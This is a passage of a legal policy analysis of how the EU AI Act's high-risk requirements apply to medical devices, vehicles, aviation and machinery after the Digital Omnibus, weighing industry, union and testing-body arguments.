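Three articles of the AI Act let the X-ray company add the AI requirements to its existing device procedures. Article 8(2) covers testing, reporting and documentation, Article 9(10) covers risk management, and Article 17(3) covers the quality management system. For example, the company can keep a single list of risks and add the danger that the model performs poorly on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The Medical Device Coordination Group strongly encourages manufacturers to combine procedures in this way, but points out that they must still meet every requirement of both laws.

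By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply the three articles. Under the amended Article 40(2), it must also ask the European standardisation organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

Only the delegated acts under Article 2(13), due a day after the guidelines, can remove duties. They can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Risk management looks like a good candidate, since device law already requires it throughout a product's life. The rules on training data and automatic logs look much less likely to be limited, because device law has no close equivalent. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If the Commission waits until its deadline, the company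 may not know which duties still apply until early 2028.

Medical device manufacturers also cannot rely on the new Article 42(3), under which a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices are outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, so their manufacturers must show compliance with those requirements separately.

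### What device law already covers

The device industry argues that the AI Act mostly requires what manufacturers already do. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the European trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that detects cancer in pathology samples. Its developer must already prove clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety throughout the product's life. The association claims that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

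This objection is weak against the law as it stands, because Article 43(3) does not create a separate pathway. The association's better argument is that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so it makes sense to manage both in one framework. Whether device law alone can be that framework depends on what it leaves out. The Medical Device Coordination Group concludes that the two device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", and its answers show where the differences are.

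| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the intended patients | Quality rules and bias checks for the training, validation and testing data |
| Records | Tracing of devices through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the AI operates |
| Human control | Safe design and fewer errors in use | Oversight measures suited to the AI's risk and autonomy |
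| Type of harm | Mainly health and safety | Also fundamental rights, including discrimination |
| After sale | Monitoring and reporting of incidents | Monitoring by the hospital, and of interactions with other AI systems where relevant |

These differences are smaller than they first appear. If the X-ray software finds 95% of tumours in men but only 80% in women, and the clinical study reports results by sex, the notified body can see the gap and object under device law. The Medical Device Coordination Group already expects manufacturers' data to reflect patients' age, sex and ethnicity.

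But the main test under device law is whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. Software that finds 80% of tumours might pass, because women could still be better off with it than with no software. The AI Act also requires the company to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps to prevent it. A study of the finished product would often reveal the gap but not its cause. The Act also lets the notified body examine the training images, which may show why the gap exists.

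Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* argues for keeping these duties. The organisation, which campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, warned members of Parliament that moving devices to Section B would leave medical AI with a high-risk label but no meaningful obligations. It cites Hannah van Kolfschooten's 2023 article on "digital ageism", or bias in medical AI against older people. It also argues that doctors and patients will not adopt medical AI unless they trust it.

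Judging by the joint guidance, the industry is largely right about risk management, clinical performance and monitoring, where companies will mostly extend existing work, but wrong about training data, logs and fundamental rights. Legislators could write the requirements in these last three areas into device law instead, but for now, of the two laws, only the AI Act contains them in full.

### The proposal to move device law to Section B

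The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) of 16 December 2025 would simplify the two device regulations and move them from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke calls the move "small but impactful". The X-ray reader would still be high-risk, but Articles 8 to 15 would no longer apply to it directly.

Commentators describe the replacement differently. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD thinks the AI requirements would effectively move into Annex I of the device regulations, which contains their safety and performance requirements. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes a weaker link, in which a new Article 5(8) of the Medical Devices Regulation would require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it adopts delegated and implementing acts. BVMed,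 the German medical technology association, supports the change and says it would allow AI requirements to be integrated. If Gleiss Lutz is right, the AI requirements would not protect patients until the Commission adopted such acts.

Parliament voted in March 2026 to move the device laws out of Section A, as Medical Device Network reports, but in the 7 May agreement on the Digital Omnibus it accepted that they would stay there. The question remained open because the December proposal is separate legislation. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected the overlap between the device laws and the AI Act to be settled mainly through that proposal. In July, the German Medical Association (2026) was still commenting on the planned move, which it understood would exempt AI devices from most of the AI Act.

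Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text before the law changes.

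For now, the X-ray company has to prepare for the Section A rules. If the move goes ahead, Article 43(3) and the delegated acts under Article 2(13) will no longer apply to its software. In that case, notified bodies that work only on medical devices may have applied for an AI Act designation they do not need.

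## Vehicles, aircraft and machinery: AI rules set through sector law

Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, trains and drones, get their AI requirements only through their own sector laws. The Commission must write such requirements for machinery by a fixed date, but its duty for the rest of Section B is much weaker.

### The duty to take the AI requirements into account

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act each add a clause to one of the eight Section B laws other than the Machinery Regulation. The clause applies when the Commission writes certain detailed rules under that law.

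| Article | Field | Commission rules affected |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Civil aviation security | Specifications and approval procedures for security equipment |
| 103 | Agricultural and forestry vehicles | Detailed approval requirements |
| 104 | Two- or three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles | Detailed approval requirements |
| 105 | Marine equipment | Technical specifications and testing standards |
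| 106 | Rail interoperability | Technical specifications for the rail system |
| 107 | Motor vehicles: approval | Changes to the list of approval requirements |
| 108 | Civil aviation | Airworthiness, air traffic management and drones |
| 109 | Motor vehicles: general safety | Rules for automated vehicles |

In most of these laws, the clause concerns AI systems that are safety components. When the Commission adopts rules on such systems, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account".

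The clause requires little of the Commission. It applies only if the Commission decides to write new rules, and it sets no date for that. The Commission must then consider data quality, logging, human oversight and the other subjects of Articles 8 to 15, but it may weaken a requirement or leave it out. It need not consider the provider's quality management system or the reporting of serious incidents, which other articles cover. Under Recital 44, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, the Commission should also respect the "technical and regulatory specificities" of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

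The clause still has some legal force. If the Commission regulated a self-driving system without considering training data, a court could find that it had ignored a duty. A reasoned decision that the existing vehicle tests are good enough would be much harder to challenge.

### What vehicle and aviation rules contain so far

The EU's main rules on self-driving vehicles are four years older than Articles 102 to 109, which have applied since 27 July 2026. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles must convince a public authority that the driving system is safe before the authority approves that type of vehicle. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the system tested in traffic scenarios. The manufacturer must also report safety problems once the vehicles are on the road.

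Several of these duties resemble those in the AI Act, although none comes from it. The main difference is that vehicle approval mostly tests how the finished system behaves, while Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to develop it. A shuttle bus might stop for every pedestrian in the test scenarios even though its training images contained hardly any wheelchair users. The Commission will have to consider Article 10 when it next amends the 2022 rules, but it has no deadline for amending them.

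In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in aviation, with detailed specifications based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

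The Digital Omnibus on AI added the same clause to seven more articles of the aviation safety regulation (27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53). These concern pilot training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. As a result, the Commission must now consider the AI requirements in most areas of aviation safety, including crewed flight, although the legislators called the change a "technical correction".

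Because the clause refers to safety components and not to high-risk systems, it covers even an AI safety system in an airliner's cockpit, which Annex I does not make high-risk. Such a system could therefore face requirements modelled on Articles 8 to 15 without being classified as high-risk.

### Optional testing in real conditions

Under Article 60a, a member state may let companies test high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions, outside a regulatory sandbox. To do so, it must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. The company must agree on a testing plan with the responsible authority.

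Many of the conditions come from Article 60, which governs similar tests for other high-risk AI. Participants must give informed consent, and a test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Article 60a leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse the AI's decisions. That condition would make little sense for actions such as braking a car, which can't be undone.

The tests are meant to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles do not apply directly to Section B products. According to a draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), this is because the tests need a benchmark where a sector law has no corresponding rules yet. The sector law's requirements still apply during a test, except where they would make the test impossible.

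### Machinery's stronger duty

When the legislators moved machinery to Section B, they went further than the weak clause. Under the amended Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" adding requirements for high-risk AI to the essential requirements in Annex III of that regulation.

| | Vehicles and aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission write AI rules? | No | Yes |
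| Deadline | None | The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Role of the AI Act's requirements | The Commission takes them into account | The new rules must reflect the relevant ones |
| AI Act articles concerned | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 |
| AI systems concerned | Safety components | Systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) |

The additional articles cover quality management (17), keeping logs (19), monitoring after sale (72) and reporting serious incidents (73). The Commission must also ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Leaving out training data altogether would almost certainly breach this duty, whereas for cars the Commission might be able to leave it out.

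The Commission still has some discretion, because it only has to reflect the "relevant" requirements. It also has to fit them into a list of health and safety requirements. A rule on accuracy fits easily, but a quality management system is harder to include because it is a duty of the company, not a property of the machine. Protection against discrimination is harder still, unless the discrimination also makes the machine less safe, for example when a detector fails to detect people with darker skin.

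Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission should adopt the acts by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will want the text much sooner. In August 2026 vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association, noted that the Commission had not yet adopted the acts. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft since then. If it misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machines, which would be subject only to the present machinery rules.

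Machine builders may also lose the exemption for models already on sale. Article 111(2) exempts older models from the AI Act, but the new requirements will be part of machinery law, which normally applies to every unit sold. Unless the delegated acts contain a similar exemption, a robot model launched in 2027 might need changes before its manufacturer can sell more units after August 2028.

### Using AI Act standards in the meantime

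Under a new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow the harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act until machinery law has its own for AI. A system that follows them is presumed to conform to the requirements of Annex III on high-risk AI.

This is of little use for now, because most of the AI Act standards are still in development. Annex III also has no requirements written specifically for high-risk AI until the delegated acts apply, so the presumption covers little. It should become useful in 2028 if the AI Act standards are ready before the machinery ones. Until standards exist, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to follow the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

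### What machinery law already requires of AI

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, was written with AI in mind. It has rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly that the system can change how it works by learning. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The system must also record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data are kept for a year so that an authority can check whether the machine complies.

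The Machinery Regulation has its own Annex I, which lists types of machinery that need stricter assessment. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must always use a notified body, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Manufacturers of Part B products can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A machine with a valid certificate under the old Machinery Directive may need a supplementary one for AI safety.

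Lawyers and engineers disagree about which systems are "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a system that keeps learning while in use in a factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale, which is the more cautious design for a safety function. A *Joint industry position* on the regulation argues that differing views on which products need which assessment can affect machine design. The expert group is preparing a non-binding guide with a part on AI.

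### A robot arm under the old and new texts

Suppose a company sells a robot arm with cameras and an AI system that stops the arm when a person comes near. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French body on occupational risks, uses a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects machine safety. The company's system is a safety component because it is meant to protect people. If it also keeps learning after installation, it falls under Part A and the company needs a notified body, which makes the system high-risk under both the 2024 text and the present one.

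| | 2024 text | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements are | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, once amended |
| When they apply | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, if the Commission is on time |
| Outside assessment | One machinery procedure that includes the AI Act's requirements | One machinery procedure |
| Access to training data | The notified body can examine them under Annex VII of the AI Act | No equivalent right yet |
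| Duties of the factory using the robot | Article 26 of the AI Act | None under the AI Act |
| Penalties | AI Act fines | National penalties under machinery law |

Suppose the company trained the system mostly on pictures of workers in bright safety vests, and it often misses people in dark overalls. Under the 2024 text, the company would have had to check whether its data represented the people in a real factory, and the notified body could have looked at the training pictures. Under the present text, the company must still build a safe machine, and a good test with people in dark clothes would reveal the fault. But until the delegated acts apply, no rule specifically requires the company to examine the training data. Even then, the notified body may not have the same access to that data, because the delegated acts change the safety requirements in Annex III and not the assessment procedures.

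If the company freezes the model before sale, the built-in AI might not be high-risk. An industrial robot is not in Part A or Part B merely because it is a robot, so if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the company can assess the whole robot itself, even without harmonised standards. The built-in AI would then be neither high-risk nor covered by the delegated acts. If the company sold the same frozen system separately, as a device for detecting people, it would fall under Part B. It would then be high-risk on the Commission's broad reading of "required", discussed above for toys. The new requirements might therefore depend on whether the company sells the software separately or as part of the robot.

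### How the deal came to cover only machinery

The Commission's November 2025 proposal left machinery in Section A. It amended only the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation, as did the Council of the EU's presidency draft of 5 March 2026. Parliament wanted to move all 12 laws then in Section A to Section B. industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, objected to a proposal that also covered 12 laws, including those on machinery and protective equipment.

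The negotiators failed to agree in late April but reached a deal on 7 May. It moved machinery to Section B and kept the other 11 laws in Section A. For those 11, the legislators created the delegated acts under Article 2(13), which can remove duplicate duties one at a time. Parliament approved the deal without further changes on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

Recital 42 justifies the choice of machinery by its "specific nature", possible overlaps between the two laws and the need for simpler rules. The overlap argument also applies to most of Section A. A better reason, not given in the recital, is that the Machinery Regulation is newer than most of the other laws and already has rules for self-learning systems that the Commission can build on.

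### The dispute over a single rulebook

The machine builders' association VDMA argues that the law already regulates machine safety strictly, including the use of AI, and that the EU can simplify industrial AI rules without creating loopholes. The German government also wanted a single rulebook for industry. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says the aim is one conformity assessment procedure, not deregulation, and points out that cars already have such an arrangement.

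ZVEI also cites Commission estimates that the AI Act could add up to €319,000 in compliance costs for a single high-risk product. The estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 if a company can build on existing systems, such as risk management, although ZVEI expects the actual costs to be higher. The lower range is probably more accurate for an established machine builder, which must already assess risks under machinery law. Most of that cost will return in 2028 if the delegated acts reflect the AI Act's requirements.

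Article 43(3) already combined the AI check with the product's own assessment, which weakens the argument about duplicate procedures. Machine builders do benefit from having one legal text, one set of definitions and eventually one set of standards, because engineers cannot easily separate the risk of a faulty detector from the risk of a moving arm. But the comparison with cars should worry anyone who wants the same protection, since the Commission has no deadline for writing AI requirements for cars.

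Trade unions argue for keeping common rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record. They fear a "watered-down version" of the safeguards and want clear milestones well before 2028. They add that AI Act standards cannot make up for missing legal requirements, since a standard can explain a legal requirement but cannot create one.

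The warning of a two-year limbo is somewhat overstated. The high-risk rules for products still in Section A also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the delegated acts are late or weak. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require records of safety decisions by self-learning systems, although these are for the authorities, not machine operators. ETUC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* itself cites the regulation's independent assessment of AI safety functions as a protection worth defending against calls for delay.

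Testing bodies, consumer groups and other civil society organisations also wanted common rules. TÜV AI.Lab's *KI in sektoraler Regulierung* (2026), from the German testing industry, considers how AI differs from ordinary software and examines the Section A laws one by one. The strongest reason for a general law is that biased data or an unstable model can cause similar problems in a lift, a toy or a robot, and 12 sets of rules could easily become inconsistent. Testing companies have a commercial interest in strict rules on outside assessment, but this does not make the argument wrong. The duty to keep machinery rules consistent with the AI Act addresses much of the argument, though only for machinery.

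industriAll Europe objects that the strongest safeguards no longer apply automatically to machines. This is true, and for some safeguards the delegated acts may not restore them. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, for example, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Article 26 is not among the articles that the machinery rules must reflect. A factory that installs the robot arm therefore has no duty under the AI Act to tell its workers that an AI system decides when the arm stops.
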